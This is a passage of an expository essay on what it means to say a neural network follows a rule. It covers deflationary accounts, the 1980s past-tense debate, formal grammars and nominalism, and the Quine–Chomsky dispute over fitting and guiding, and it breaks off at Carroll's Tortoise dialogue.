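# Describing the rules a neural network follows without positing extra rule-entities

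## What it means to say that a network follows a rule

A neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers using many adjustable values. Its builders set those values by training the network on examples, without writing instructions for the task. Short rules still describe much of what trained networks do, such as adding numbers, forming past tenses and making verbs agree with their subjects. Philosophers, linguists and AI researchers disagree about what such a description commits them to. Saying "the network follows rule R" may only ascribe a property to the network, or it may imply that something more exists, such as an abstract object, a sentence-like item stored inside the network, or a fact about what the network ought to produce.

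In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a network to add modulo 59, which is ordinary addition except that the count goes back to 0 after 58. So 17 + 32 gives 49, but 40 + 30 gives 11. They withheld about 30% of the 3,481 (59 × 59) ordered pairs of numbers from training, in every form. If they withheld 1 + 3, for example, no exercise set a variable c to 1 and then asked for c + 3. The trained network was right on 99.4% of the withheld pairs, although nobody had put a rule for adding into it and the only such rule was in the program that produced the exercises.

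Success of this kind depends on the training. Exoo and colleagues found that their networks needed to see at least about a quarter of the pairs before they could handle the rest. Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, trained networks on ordinary addition of three-digit numbers, using only 0.4% of the million possible pairs. A standard network got about 1% of the remaining sums right, but 39% of the individual digits.

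### Weights, training and tokens

Each unit in a neural network multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and passes on a signal that depends on the total. Pater (2018), in *Generative linguistics and neural networks at 60*, gives a small example. One input stands for "black" and has a weight of 0.75, and another stands for "star" and has a weight of 0.34. The output unit switches on when the total exceeds 0.5. A black star gives 1.09 and a black diamond gives 0.75, so both switch it on. A white star gives 0.34 and a white diamond gives 0, so neither does. The rule "respond to black objects" describes this network's behavior perfectly, although the network contains only two weights and a threshold.

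Training sets the weights, which start at zero or at random values. An algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output on each example with the desired output and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Most networks have several layers of units because a single layer of weights cannot compute some simple functions of its inputs, such as Pater's example, "black or a star, but not both".

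A language model is a network trained on text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. In the arithmetic experiments of *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), for instance, the number 349 becomes the three tokens 3, 4 and 9. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P(next token | all the tokens so far)

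*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might assign the highest probability to "be". A further step picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The dominant design, the transformer, has a mechanism called attention that lets the processing of one token draw on the others. The network that adds modulo 59 is a very small transformer, and its "answer" to 17 + 32 is the token with the highest probability. Chatbot developers train their models further on sample conversations and people's rankings of responses.

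The training objective explains how a language model got its weights, but it doesn't fully describe what the trained network does. A model trained to predict tokens may therefore also be adding. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model cannot be adding because it only predicts tokens. To find out whether a network adds, someone has to examine the trained network.

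### Three uses of the word "rule"

A rule can be a statement, such as "add the two numbers and, if the total is 59 or more, subtract 59". People can write it down, translate it or forget it. A rule can also be a regularity in behaviour, such as the match between the small transformer's outputs and the true sums, which would hold even if nobody had described it. Or it can be a standard of correctness, by which 11 is the right answer to 40 + 30 and 12 is a mistake, however often a system outputs 12.

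A pupil can recite the statement and still get the sums wrong. A system can show a strong regularity and still occasionally breach the standard, as the transformer does on 0.6% of the withheld pairs. In one sense, every network also has a perfect regularity. The blog post *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* observes that a language model always follows one very complex rule: it converts the input into a vector, multiplies that by huge matrices many times, and produces an output. Nobody disputes this, but it is debatable whether the complex rule reduces to a simple one, such as addition, over some range of inputs.

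### What philosophers have posited

Many accounts of rule-following posit a rule-entity, something beyond a system's behaviour and workings that is meant to explain its following a rule. There are three main candidates.

One possible rule-entity is an abstract object. On this view, the addition function exists outside space and time and has a value for every pair of numbers, and a system that adds stands in some relation to it. The object was meant to explain how a rule can cover infinitely many cases that nobody has worked out, and how a child, an abacus and a transformer can follow the same rule when they have no parts in common. But if addition exists in this way, so does every other function that agrees with it on the training examples, and the view still has to explain what relates the network to addition rather than to one of those. That explanation will presumably mention the network's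 behaviour or its workings, and then it is unclear what the object contributes.

Another candidate is an inner inscription, a sentence-like item that the system's machinery reads and applies, roughly as a processor executes a line of code. This was meant to explain why behaviour extends so systematically to new cases, and how speakers can apply a grammar they cannot state. A puzzle of Lewis Carroll's counts against it as a general account. In the blog post's summary, a person can accept many statements of a rule without following it. A stored sentence does nothing until some machinery applies it. If applying it always required another stored sentence, the process would never start, so at some point the machinery must work in the right way without one. Particular systems can still contain inscriptions, as ordinary computer programs do, but following a rule cannot in general consist in having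 one.

The last candidate, an irreducible fact about correctness, was meant to explain error. When a system outputs 12 for 40 + 30, it seems natural to say that it has added wrongly. One could also say that it has correctly followed a different rule that gives 12 for this sum. Past behaviour does not decide between these descriptions, since any finite run of behaviour fits many rules. The blog post credits this point to Wittgenstein and illustrates it with a child who continues the series 1, 3, 5, 7 with 111, because the child is listing the roots of (x−1)(x−3)(x−5)(x−7)(x−111) = 0. Saul Kripke developed a general scepticism from such cases, asking what makes it true that anyone has ever meant addition. One response is that there are facts about what a system ought to output, beyond all the facts about what it does and how it works.

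Rival rules of this sort occur in practice with networks. Parity is the task of saying whether the number of 1s in a pair of digits is odd or even. Suppose a network trains on 00, 01 and 10 but not 11. The rule "say odd if there is at least one 1" agrees with parity on all three training cases but gives the wrong answer on 11. In a parity test of this kind, Ma and colleagues found that standard transformers got every seen case right and every unseen case wrong in all five training runs. The networks had fitted a simpler function than parity.

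### The deflationary thesis

The deflationary account tries to do without all of these entities. It has the form of a schema:

S follows R if and only if S has property P.

Here S is a system, R is a rule, and P is some property of S's behaviour or workings. The account adds that we need to posit nothing further. When we say that a stone weighs three kilograms, we use a number to pick out a property of the stone, but the number is not inside the stone and does not affect the scales. In the same way, we can use a rule to pick out a property of a network. A deflationist can accept that numbers and functions exist, and that some machines contain written instructions, but denies that following R consists in a link to such a thing.

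The schema has no content until P is specified, and choosing P is most of the difficulty. The simplest choice is the system's actual outputs, so that S follows R if its outputs so far agree with R. This nearly works for addition modulo 59, because a tester can check all 3,481 pairs. Ordinary addition has infinitely many pairs, so any record of outputs covers a negligible share of them and also agrees with countless other rules. A system that had never been run would follow every rule, because it would have no outputs that disagree with any of them.

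P might instead concern what the system can generate, whether or not it ever does, which is how the theory of formal grammars treats rules. Or P might be a disposition, meaning what the system would do under given conditions, including conditions that never arise. Both choices cover the untested sums, but they also raise the question of what range of numbers the rule applies to. *Too Big to Think* (2025) reports on a small transformer that solved unseen single-digit problems such as 5 + 7 perfectly. On problems with at least one number between 10 and 19, it got 0% of the additions and 4.75% of the subtractions right. Its dispositions match addition over one range but not just outside it. A deflationist can say that it follows a rule for adding single digits, but then needs a reason for drawing the boundary there, other than that the answers stop being correct. Dispositions also include dispositions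 to make mistakes. If P requires a perfect match, the transformer with 99.4% does not follow addition, and neither does an accountant who sometimes makes errors.

Finally, P might be a matter of causal organisation. A table that lists the answer to each of the 3,481 sums has the same outputs and the same dispositions to answer as a device that answers all of them by a single process. Anyone who thinks that only the device really adds must look for P in how the answers are produced. This position is still deflationary, because an arrangement of causes is part of the system's workings and not an extra entity. But it makes rule-following much harder to establish, since asking the system for sums is no longer enough.

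The whole approach would be weakened if, for every proposed P, we found a system that has P but plainly does not follow R, or if nobody could specify P without relying on a prior notion of the correct answer.

### The past-tense dispute

The argument over whether neural networks follow rules took shape in the 1980s, with the past tense of English verbs as its test case. The network under debate had a single layer of adjustable weights and handled only verbs, so we can't judge current models by its failures. But the debate remains the clearest case of two camps disagreeing about whether a rule lay behind the same set of outputs.

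Children learning English add "-ed" to invented verbs, and for a time they say "goed" or "wented". Many linguists took this as evidence that the child has acquired a rule. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland attacked one version of that idea, which they called the "explicit inaccessible rule" view. It holds that rules are stored in the mind as propositions that the language machinery can use but the speaker cannot report. They proposed that rules might describe the machinery's performance without being written anywhere in it. They gave the example of a honeycomb, whose regular structure comes from the forces that balls of wax exert on one another under pressure. A rule can describe that structure, but the process that produces it contains no statement of the rule.

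Their network had 460 input units and 460 output units, each standing for a combination of features of neighbouring sounds. Every input was connected to every output, which makes 211,600 weights, all starting at zero. The network received the sound of a verb's stem and produced a pattern for the past tense. When an output unit wrongly stayed off, the learning procedure raised its weights from the active inputs, and it lowered them when the unit wrongly came on. Training began with ten passes through ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. The next 190 passes included 410 more verbs, most of them regular. Performance on the common irregular verbs started well, fell when the network began adding "-ed" to them after the regular verbs were introduced, and slowly recovered. Children learning the past tense go through a similar sequence.

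Rumelhart and McClelland then froze the weights and tested 86 new verbs, of which 72 were regular. The network could produce several candidate forms for a verb, each with a strength between 0 and 1, and they counted any form that reached 0.2. The results for the 72 regular verbs were as follows:

| Forms that reached the threshold | Number of verbs |
|---|---|
| Only the correct form | 48 |
| The correct form and at least one wrong form | 12 |
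| Only wrong forms | 6 |
| None | 6 |

Some of the errors look like a child's, such as "slept" for the past tense of "slip". Others do not, such as "toureder" for "tour", or "membled", which the network produced alongside "mailed" for "mail". It produced no response above the threshold for six verbs, including "jump" and "soak".

How well the model did depends on the scoring. Rumelhart and McClelland stressed that the correct form was among the answers for 60 of the 66 verbs that got any answer. They added that children in a classic experiment had given the regular past of invented verbs only 51% of the time. Pinker and Prince, in their 1988 critique *On Language and Connectionism*, counted a verb as a failure unless it got a single clean answer. By that count the model failed on 24 of the 72 verbs (33%), and they judged 20 of those failures (28% of the sample) to be seriously wrong. They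 also rejected the comparison with children. They argued that children grow into adults, who all know the past tense of "soak", so a theory of the mature speaker has to explain why the errors stop.

Pinker and Prince attributed the failures to the network's lack of a variable, something that stands for any verb stem regardless of its sound. The network had only responses to particular sounds, so it could fail to produce a past tense for a new verb that resembled the training verbs too little or resembled the wrong ones. For the same reason, it could not give different past tenses to "ring" and "wring", which sound alike. A rule in their sense adds the ending to a stem simply because it is a stem. McClelland and Patterson, who oppose the symbolic view, describe such a rule as applying uniformly, regardless of the verb's sound, meaning or frequency.

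Pinker and Prince denied that a real rule has to be an inscription, although Rumelhart and McClelland's choice of target encouraged readers to see the dispute as one over whether there are sentences in the head. They argued that if hardware realised a system of rules so that all its consequences held, the rules would be exactly true of the hardware. In their simple example, the weight from each input unit to its matching output unit is 1 and all the other weights are 0, so the network copies whatever it receives. "Copy the input" describes this network exactly, even though no part of it reads an instruction. For harder cases, they suggested asking why the network has the structure it has. The network implements the rule if its structure makes sense only in the light of the rule, but the rule is a by-product if the structure follows from general facts about units and connections.

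In terms of the schema, neither camp needed a rule-entity. Rumelhart and McClelland took a rule to be a description that behaviour may fit more or less closely. Pinker and Prince wanted the network to be organised so that it treats all stems alike, which is a stronger property. They were right that the 1986 model lacked this property, and its errors are good evidence for that, but they had much less reason to conclude the same about networks in general.

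Looking back on the dispute after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut found it unclear who "won". Pater argues that both traditions learned from it and that their labels hid how much they could share, since networks can use symbols and rules can have probabilities. Networks have since changed a great deal. A language model that merely matched the verb to the nearest noun would favour "is" over "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Millière and Buckner report many tests, covering this and many other constructions, in which modern models' predictions are sensitive to the abstract structure of the sentence.

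## Formal rules as descriptions of what can be generated

Logicians and linguists have worked out in detail how a rule can pick out a property. A formal system consists of a stock of symbols, one or more starting strings, and a list of permitted steps for turning one string into another. The symbols need not mean anything. Nefdt (2024), in *Pullum's philosophy of linguistics*, gives a tiny example with the symbols a, b and S, where S is also the starting string:

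S → ab

S → aSb

From here on, S is only a symbol, and M will stand for a system. The arrow permits anyone to replace S with whatever stands to the right of it. A derivation is a list of strings that begins with a starting string, and in which each later line comes from the one before by a single permitted step. Here is a derivation of aaabbb:

| Line | String | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | starting string |
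| 2 | aSb | S → aSb |
| 3 | aaSbb | S → aSb |
| 4 | aaabbb | S → ab |

The derivation is complete because only a's and b's remain, and no step replaces those.

Each use of S → aSb adds one a to the left of S and one b to the right, and S → ab replaces S with one a and one b. Every line of a derivation therefore has equal numbers of a's and b's, with all the a's in front. Conversely, using S → aSb n − 1 times and then S → ab once produces n a's followed by n b's. The system therefore generates ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, written aⁿbⁿ for n ≥ 1. It does not generate aab, because no derivation ends in that string.

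A grammar generates a string if and only if it is possible to get from S to that string in finitely many permitted steps, whether or not anyone takes them. *The prehistory of generative grammar and Chomsky's debt to Emil Post* points out that such a grammar takes no input and yields no output, so it isn't an algorithm in the usual sense. It defines the set of complete strings that can be reached from the starting string. The grammar doesn't specify which step to take when both are available, and someone who always chose S → aSb would never finish a string. It also doesn't generate ab before aaabbb. One machine might print the strings in order of length, and another might test strings by repeatedly deleting an ab from the middle. The same two productions describe both the set of strings the first machine prints and the set the second accepts.

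### From Post's logic to Chomsky's grammars

Systems of this kind began as an attempt to keep meaning out of logical proof. In *Principia Mathematica* (1910–1913), Whitehead and Russell stated a basic rule of inference, modus ponens, as "Anything implied by a true elementary proposition is true". Applying this rule requires knowing what implication and truth are. In 1918 the logician C. I. Lewis proposed treating inference as an operation on marks. If a list contains both "(P ⊃ Q)" and "P", where P and Q are any strings of marks, one may add "Q" to the list. A clerk could do this correctly without knowing that "⊃" means "implies".

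Emil Post, then a doctoral student at Columbia University, made the proposal exact. Post said that a string of the form (P₁ ⊃ P₂) and the string P₁ together "produce" P₂, and linguists' arrows are productions in the same sense. Post also proved that, for the simplest part of the logic in *Principia*, the derivable strings are exactly the logical truths, which can be identified independently with truth tables. By 1921 Post had generalised productions. According to Pullum (2019), in *Formalism, grammatical rules, and normativity*, the generalised productions could express any rules for deriving strings from strings. Post's severe manic-depressive illness delayed publication of the general system until 1943.

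The logician Paul Rosenbloom suggested using Post's systems in linguistics in 1950. A year later Noam Chomsky used the verb "generate" for the relation between a grammar and a string, apparently the first linguist to do so. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky aimed for a device that generates all the grammatical sequences of a language and none of the ungrammatical ones.

Chomsky later gave up that goal, as Ott (2017) recounts in *Strong Generative Capacity and the Empirical Base of Linguistic Theory*. From about 1980, Chomsky meant his grammars to generate structures that link sound to meaning, including structures for sentences that speakers reject. These grammars generate a structure for "I know who John kissed Mary", which is wrong because "who" has no role to play. A separate principle of interpretation accounts for that problem. Ott complains that linguists still test grammars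 by asking whether strings sound acceptable. Two grammars can generate the same strings but give them different structures, so anyone who describes a system by what it generates has to specify whether they mean strings or structures.

### Why nobody can obey a production

Linguists call productions "rules", and Pullum, in *Rules of Grammar*, argues that the name is badly misleading. People can follow or flout an ordinary rule, and someone in charge can enforce or waive it. "The bishop moves diagonally" is a rule of this sort, because it defines what counts as correct. The production S → aSb is not a rule of this sort. Alone it generates no strings, because every replacement for S contains another S. Together with S → ab it generates aⁿbⁿ. If we add S → bSa, the system also generates baba, so including S → aSb does not even guarantee that the strings begin with a.

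Pullum makes the same point about PP → P NP. By itself, this rule doesn't imply that a preposition phrase consists of a preposition followed by a noun phrase, though readers usually take it that way. Other rules might build preposition phrases differently or erase them, and another operation might move every preposition after its noun phrase. Only the whole grammar has consequences for what sentences look like. Chomsky conceded in 1986 that scientists wouldn't describe a person as following a rule of this type.

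In the deflationary schema, R therefore has to be a whole system of productions or a different kind of rule. Saying that the network follows S → aSb ascribes no property to its outputs unless we also specify the rest of the grammar.

Pullum prefers the latter. On this alternative, a grammar is a finite set of statements, each of which is true or false of a given structure. For non-empty strings of a's and b's, two statements would be enough:

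- No b comes before an a.
- There are as many a's as b's.

Both are true of aaabbb. The string aab has its letters in the right order but too many a's, while ba has the right numbers in the wrong order. Unlike a production, each statement keeps its content when the other is taken away. Pullum's real examples concern the tree diagrams that linguists draw for sentences. One is that a verb precedes a noun phrase with the same parent in the tree, which holds in English, while the reverse holds in Turkish. Another is that every preposition phrase has a preposition as its head:

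∀x [PP(x) → ∃y (Head(x, y) ∧ P(y))]

In words, for every x that is a preposition phrase, some y is the head of x and is a preposition.

A sentence can violate some statements of this kind and satisfy the rest, so it can fail by degrees. George W. Bush's "Is our children learning?" violates only the requirement that verb and subject agree. A generative grammar either generates that sentence or doesn't, and if it doesn't, it provides no description of the sentence. Pullum also cites "Either I or my brother am responsible", which sounds wrong, and sounds no better with "is" or "are". Each version satisfies nearly all, but not all, of the requirements of English.

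Nefdt thinks Pullum exaggerates the rivalry between the two kinds of grammar. Mathematicians have shown that certain logics can define the same sets of strings as certain classes of productions, including the class that contains the grammar for aⁿbⁿ. The two kinds of grammar may then be alternative models of one language. These theorems weaken the case for treating the choice between them as fundamental. But the theorems compare whole grammars, so they don't affect Pullum's observation that a single production has no content of its own.

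A deflationist should be more cautious about Pullum's further claim that the statements in a grammar are normative. On his view, they define what is correct in, say, Standard English, and their authority comes from the practice of its speakers. They impose no duty to speak Standard English, just as the rules of chess don't forbid anyone to stop playing. But "this tree has a verb before its noun phrase" can be true whether or not anything makes such trees correct. The logical notation expresses only the description, so the claim about correctness needs a separate defence.

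### Generable properties

We can now state one version of the deflationary thesis precisely. Let L(M) be the set of strings that a system M can generate. A property is generable if it depends on L(M) alone, so that any two systems with the same L(M) either both have the property or both lack it. Being able to generate aaabbb is a generable property, and so is never generating a string that begins with b. Reaching aaabbb in three steps is not, and neither is having exactly two productions. On this version:

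M follows the aⁿbⁿ rule if and only if L(M) = {aⁿbⁿ : n ≥ 1}.

Extensionally equivalent systems, which yield the same outputs, therefore share all their generable properties. For example, the productions S → aB, B → b and B → Sb also generate aⁿbⁿ, but by different steps.

L(M) is well defined for a grammar, because "can generate" means that a derivation exists. A trained network does not come with a list of productions. Pullum allows that chatbots may have grammars implicitly present in their structure, but adds that nobody has made clear how to extract one. A language model also assigns probabilities to its outputs, so someone has to decide which outputs belong in L(M). Applying L(M) to physical systems therefore requires an explanation of "can" that does not depend on a list of productions.

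The definition also seems to bring back abstract objects, because it uses an infinite set whose members are not marks on any particular page. A deflationist can use the set to describe the system without treating the set as a rule-entity, just as we can use a number to state a weight. That leaves open whether anyone could describe formal systems without any abstract objects.

### Proofs made of ink

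Nelson Goodman understood nominalism as the refusal to accept sets. In "Steps Toward a Constructive Nominalism" (1947), he and W. V. Quine tried to account for mathematicians' remarkable agreement about methods and results while treating the formulas of mathematics as strings of marks without meaning. To do this, they had to say what a formula and a proof are, mentioning only physical things.

Rossberg and Cohnitz (2009), in *Logical Consequence for Nominalists*, set out and extend the construction. It starts with predicates that are true of physical objects because of their shape, such as being a letter v, an accent or a left bracket. Another basic predicate holds of three inscriptions when one of them consists of the other two placed end to end. Definitions then build on these:

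- A string of accents is an inscription in which every character is an accent.
- A variable is a v, either alone or followed by a string of accents. Two shapes thus provide as many distinct variables as anyone has room to write.
- A formula is an inscription put together in the permitted ways from variables and logical signs.
- An immediate consequence is a formula that one application of a rule of inference yields from earlier formulas.
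- A proof is a series of lines, each of which is an axiom or an immediate consequence of earlier lines.
- A theorem is the last line of a proof.

The same method works for aⁿbⁿ. A derivation of aaabbb is a physical object consisting of four rows of marks. Each row after the first matches the row above it, except that ab or aSb replaces S. To say that the system generates aaabbb is to say that such an object exists, and the table near the start of this section is one.

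But nobody has written out a derivation of a million a's followed by a million b's. If only written derivations count, the system does not generate that string until somebody writes one. The Polish logician Stanisław Leśniewski seems to have accepted the parallel conclusion about proofs, that they come into existence when someone writes them down and cease to exist when the last copy is destroyed. Goodman and Quine avoided this conclusion by counting any suitably shaped portion of matter as an inscription, whether or not it stands out from its background. On their view, a blank sheet of paper already contains many regions shaped like proofs, and writing a proof only marks one of them in ink. The only missing proofs would be those too long to fit into the universe, and Goodman and Quine suggested that stronger rules of inference could shorten them if necessary.

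Rossberg and Cohnitz go further and count regions of space-time even if they are empty. They also assume that space-time contains infinitely many points. They answer those who find it absurd that all proofs already exist by saying that people who believe in abstract proofs also think all proofs already exist.

Alonzo Church, another logician, saw a difficulty that generosity does not remove. In a finite universe, one proof might use up all the available space. The rules would permit a further step, but there would be no room to write it, so its conclusion would not be a theorem. Likewise, there would be some largest n for which a derivation of aⁿbⁿ fits, and the system would generate nothing longer, although S → aSb sets no limit. This did not trouble Goodman, because he required at most that a good definition cover the right cases in the actual world. He also came to separate nominalism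 from the belief that there are only finitely many things. Rossberg and Cohnitz acknowledge that the result is still awkward, because the size of the universe is an empirical matter and what follows from what is not supposed to be.

A derivation-shaped region in a blank sheet of paper is relevant to what a grammar generates, but not to what a particular computer or network can do, which depends on how that device works.

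### What "can" adds

The obvious remedy is to take "can" at face value and talk about possible inscriptions. Rossberg and Cohnitz describe a mathematician who runs out of paper just before the last line of a proof. It would be madness, they write, to claim that there is no telling how the proof would go on. The rules determine the next line whether or not she finds another sheet, or the universe contains one, so this kind of possibility involves no guesswork. They also mention two variants. One is about constructible inscriptions and treats constructibility as a basic notion, and the other is about the derivations there would be if the universe were large enough. All three approaches have the same drawback. Philosophers often explain possibility through logic, by calling something possible if its negation is not a logical truth. That explanation is circular if possibility has already been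 used to explain logical consequence.

This problem seems minor for grammars, because the productions determine every case. It is more serious for physical systems. Suppose a programmer writes the two productions for aⁿbⁿ into a computer with a fixed amount of memory. At some length it will stop or fail, so L(M) is finite and the computer doesn't follow the aⁿbⁿ rule. If we imagine the memory growing as needed while everything else stays the same, L(M) is the full infinite set. The program makes it fairly clear what "everything else" covers. A trained network has no such program, and there may be several ways to imagine a larger version of it, with different outputs. L(M) then depends on both the network and a choice about which limits to ignore.

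Platonists about language avoid "can" altogether. Nefdt (2018), in *Languages and other abstract structures*, reports Jerrold Katz's argument that there are too few concrete sentences, whether in sound, ink or brains, to make a grammar's generalisations true. Katz concluded that sentences are abstract objects and that linguistics is a formal science like mathematics. Paul Postal also argued that English has no longest sentence, because there is no reason for it to stop at some length m rather than at m + 1 or m − 1. On this view, all the sentences already exist, and a grammar specifies them in the same way that the rules of a logic specify its formulas.

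Postal's argument shows that any particular cut-off would be arbitrary, but not that English has no limit. "Very very nice" is English and so is "very very very nice", but it may be vague how far the series goes, just as it is vague how many hairs a bald man can have. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz object that the comparison with numbers is circular. The axioms of arithmetic guarantee that every number has a successor, but nothing guarantees that every English sentence has a longer successor. People do not need an infinite language to keep saying new things. Pullum and Scholz estimate that there are about 10³⁴ possible haiku in Japanese, enough for poets to keep composing throughout human history without accidentally repeating one. Platonism also does little to answer the question about networks, since a Platonist still has to explain, as with addition, what connects a network with one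 abstract language and not another.

Nefdt raises another possibility, that infinity belongs to the grammars linguists use as models and not necessarily to the languages. Other sciences idealise in this way. *Infinite Idealizations* notes that population geneticists assume infinitely many organisms to cancel out genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is, but nobody infers that infinitely many exist. Pullum's statements about trees fit this view well, because they can be true of every sentence in a language whether it has a few sentences, a vast finite number or infinitely many.

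Nefdt also warns against concluding that languages are finite, because a feature of a model may turn out to be real. Paul Dirac at first thought the negative-energy solutions of his equations were only a feature of the mathematics, but they led him to predict a new particle, the positron. Finding out whether such a feature is real takes evidence about the thing modelled.

On this approach, the statement that a network generates aⁿbⁿ is an idealization, like a geneticist's assumption that a population is infinite. It is useful for string lengths at which the network's limits make no difference, and finding those lengths requires testing the network. The limits can matter even for short inputs, as they did for the small transformer that could add only single digits.

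## Fitting a rule and being guided by one

A generable property depends only on what a system can generate, so it cannot distinguish two systems that produce the same strings by different steps. Around 1970, Quine and Chomsky disagreed about whether anything else could distinguish such systems. They were arguing about English speakers, who produce grammatical sentences without being able to state the grammar, but the same question arises for trained networks.

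Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two schools in Denmark that teach boys English. One uses an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin, and the other uses a streamlined grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen. Suppose the two grammars are extensionally equivalent, meaning they permit the same sentences, and the boys all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the behaviour of all the boys, because both describe it correctly, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Both also fit the behaviour of native speakers, but neither guides them.

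Fitting is therefore a matter of true description, while guiding is a matter of cause and effect. For Quine, a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. Chomsky held that grammatical rules also guide native speakers, who can't state them. On that view, one of two extensionally equivalent grammars can be right and the other wrong, because speakers have only one of them implicitly in mind. Quine's argument against this view has five steps:

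1. A grammar fits speakers if it truly describes which strings they treat as well formed.
2. Extensionally equivalent grammars permit the same strings, so if one of them fits a speaker, they all do.
3. Native speakers cannot state any of these grammars, so none guides them in the ordinary sense.
4. If one grammar guides them implicitly and another does not, this must make some difference to how they would behave in observable circumstances.
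5. Their acceptance or rejection of strings cannot be that difference, because of step 2.

Anyone who believes in implicit guidance therefore has to name some other observable difference. Quine suggested that it might lie in which sentence transformations or inferences speakers are disposed to make or accept. He allowed that an inquiry could convince him once somebody had made the criteria clear. He also accepted unconscious conformity, since falling bodies conform to the law of falling bodies in the same way. He objected to the idea of a position halfway between fitting and guiding because nobody had said what would count as evidence for it.

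### The same strings with different trees

A very small case shows what is at issue. Here are two grammars, with S as the starting string in each:

- Grammar 1: S → aS, S → a
- Grammar 2: S → Sa, S → a

Both generate a, aa, aaa and so on, and nothing else. Their derivations of aaa differ in the middle:

| Line | Grammar 1 | Grammar 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | S |
| 2 | aS | Sa |
| 3 | aaS | Saa |
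| 4 | aaa | aaa |

Linguists record such differences in trees, written here with brackets. Grammar 1 gives [a [a [a]]], which groups the last two a's, and Grammar 2 gives [[[a] a] a], which groups the first two. No string of a's, however long, is evidence for one grammar over the other.

Ludlow (2011), in *The Philosophy of Generative Linguistics*, constructs a similar pair of grammars for a fragment of English. One grammar divides "Smith sees every dog" into "Smith" and "sees every dog", and the other divides it into "Smith sees" and "every dog". Quine thought it would be circular to ask English speakers which division is right. We don't yet know what makes a division the real one, so we don't know what we would be asking them or what their answers would show.

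### Chomsky's reply

Chomsky answered that linguists have more evidence than lists of acceptable strings, including what sentences mean. "Flying planes can be dangerous" can mean that it is dangerous to fly planes or that planes in flight are dangerous. Only a grammar that gives the sentence two trees can match each meaning with its own tree. Ludlow also lists evidence from how children acquire language, what people lose after brain damage and how they process sentences. If several grammars fit all this evidence, linguists can still prefer the simplest, as other scientists do.

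Ludlow also draws evidence from where adverbs can go. "Often" can stand before or after "flying planes", but "Flying often planes can be dangerous" is bad. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it concerns which strings are acceptable, and any grammar that allows exactly the same strings as the right grammar of English must also exclude the bad one. Trees may make the exclusion easier to state, but Quine had already accepted that they are useful for this purpose and denied that their usefulness shows that speakers tacitly prefer them.

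Chomsky's reply rests on a general view of science. Hornstein (1998), in *Noam Chomsky*, explains that Chomsky took Quine to be objecting specifically to linguistics, on the grounds that when the evidence fits several grammars, there is no right choice among them. Chomsky thought this was just the ordinary failure of evidence to settle a theory, which also happens in physics. In his view, if the best theory of a speaker's behaviour includes certain rules, we may conclude that those rules help to cause it. He also saw no reason to require that speakers be conscious of the rules, since nobody imposes a comparable condition elsewhere in science.

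The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made the claim more exact. Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, distinguished several things that people might mean when they attribute a set of rules to a system:

- The rules taken together describe the behaviour correctly.
- Groups of rules, such as those for word formation and those for pronunciation, correspond to real divisions in the system.
- Each rule corresponds to something in the system, so a system with 30 rules differs physically from an equivalent one with 40.
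- Even the symbols within each rule correspond to separate properties of the system. Pylyshyn called only these rules "explicitly" encoded.

The first claim is what Quine called fitting. The others require evidence about the inside of the system, and Pylyshyn gave examples of such evidence. If rules can be added or removed one at a time, that supports the third claim. Response times can also help if they increase with the number of steps a theory posits. For the two small grammars, if a person always paused after the first a in aaa, that would be some evidence for Grammar 1.

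This answers Quine's demand in principle, since pauses and the effects of brain damage are observable. Meeting the demand for an actual grammar is much harder. Pylyshyn, who was on Chomsky's side, recalled the "decisive failure" of one early attempt, the theory that sentences with more steps in their derivations are harder to process. Philosophers also disagree about who won the debate. Ludlow reports that Quine eventually conceded on grammars, while King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, argues against the general opinion that Chomsky's replies were adequate.

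### What equivalent grammars have in common

The philosopher Kent Johnson thinks that Chomsky didn't need to look for a single winner. Johnson, in *Notational Variants and Invariance in Linguistics*, compares grammars to temperature scales. If f is one acceptable scale, then so is any g of the form

g = αf + β, where α > 0.

For Celsius and Fahrenheit, α is 1.8 and β is 32. On the Celsius scale, 20 degrees is twice 10 degrees, but the same temperatures are 68 and 50 on the Fahrenheit scale, so "twice as hot" reflects only the choice of scale. Ratios of intervals, however, are the same on both scales. The step from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20, and in Fahrenheit these steps are 36 and 18 degrees. Johnson counts a feature as empirically meaningful only if every acceptable scale has it.

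Johnson applies the same test to grammars. Even if infinitely many grammars agree with all the evidence, as Quine supposed, we may still be able to learn from them what guides the speaker. He says the features that guide the speaker are the ones all the equivalent grammars share. A reviewer objected that the grammars might differ too much to guide a speaker in the same way. Johnson replied that if they share very little, none of them had much empirical content to begin with.

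This suits a deflationary account well. We can use a grammar to describe a speaker without being committed to everything in it, just as we can use Celsius without being committed to zero being a special temperature. However, Johnson's answer depends on what counts as evidence. If the evidence about the two small grammars consists only of strings, they share just the generable property of generating every non-empty string of a's, and we are back to fitting. If the evidence also includes pauses or the effects of damage, the two grammars may stop being equivalent, and a particular grouping of the a's may become meaningful. Discovering a true zero for temperature similarly rules out every scale that starts elsewhere. We can use Johnson's principle to decide how much of a grammar to believe, but we still need evidence about causes before we can say that any of it guides the speaker.

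### Why stated rules cannot guide every step

The Danish boys seem to be the easy case, because they can state their rules. But the puzzle that counts against inner inscriptions applies to them as well. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue from 1895, imagined Achilles trying to make the Tortoise accept a conclusion, Z, on the basis of two premises:

- A: If two things both equal a third, they equal one another.
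- B: Two sides of a certain triangle both equal a third thing.
- Z: Those two sides equal one another.

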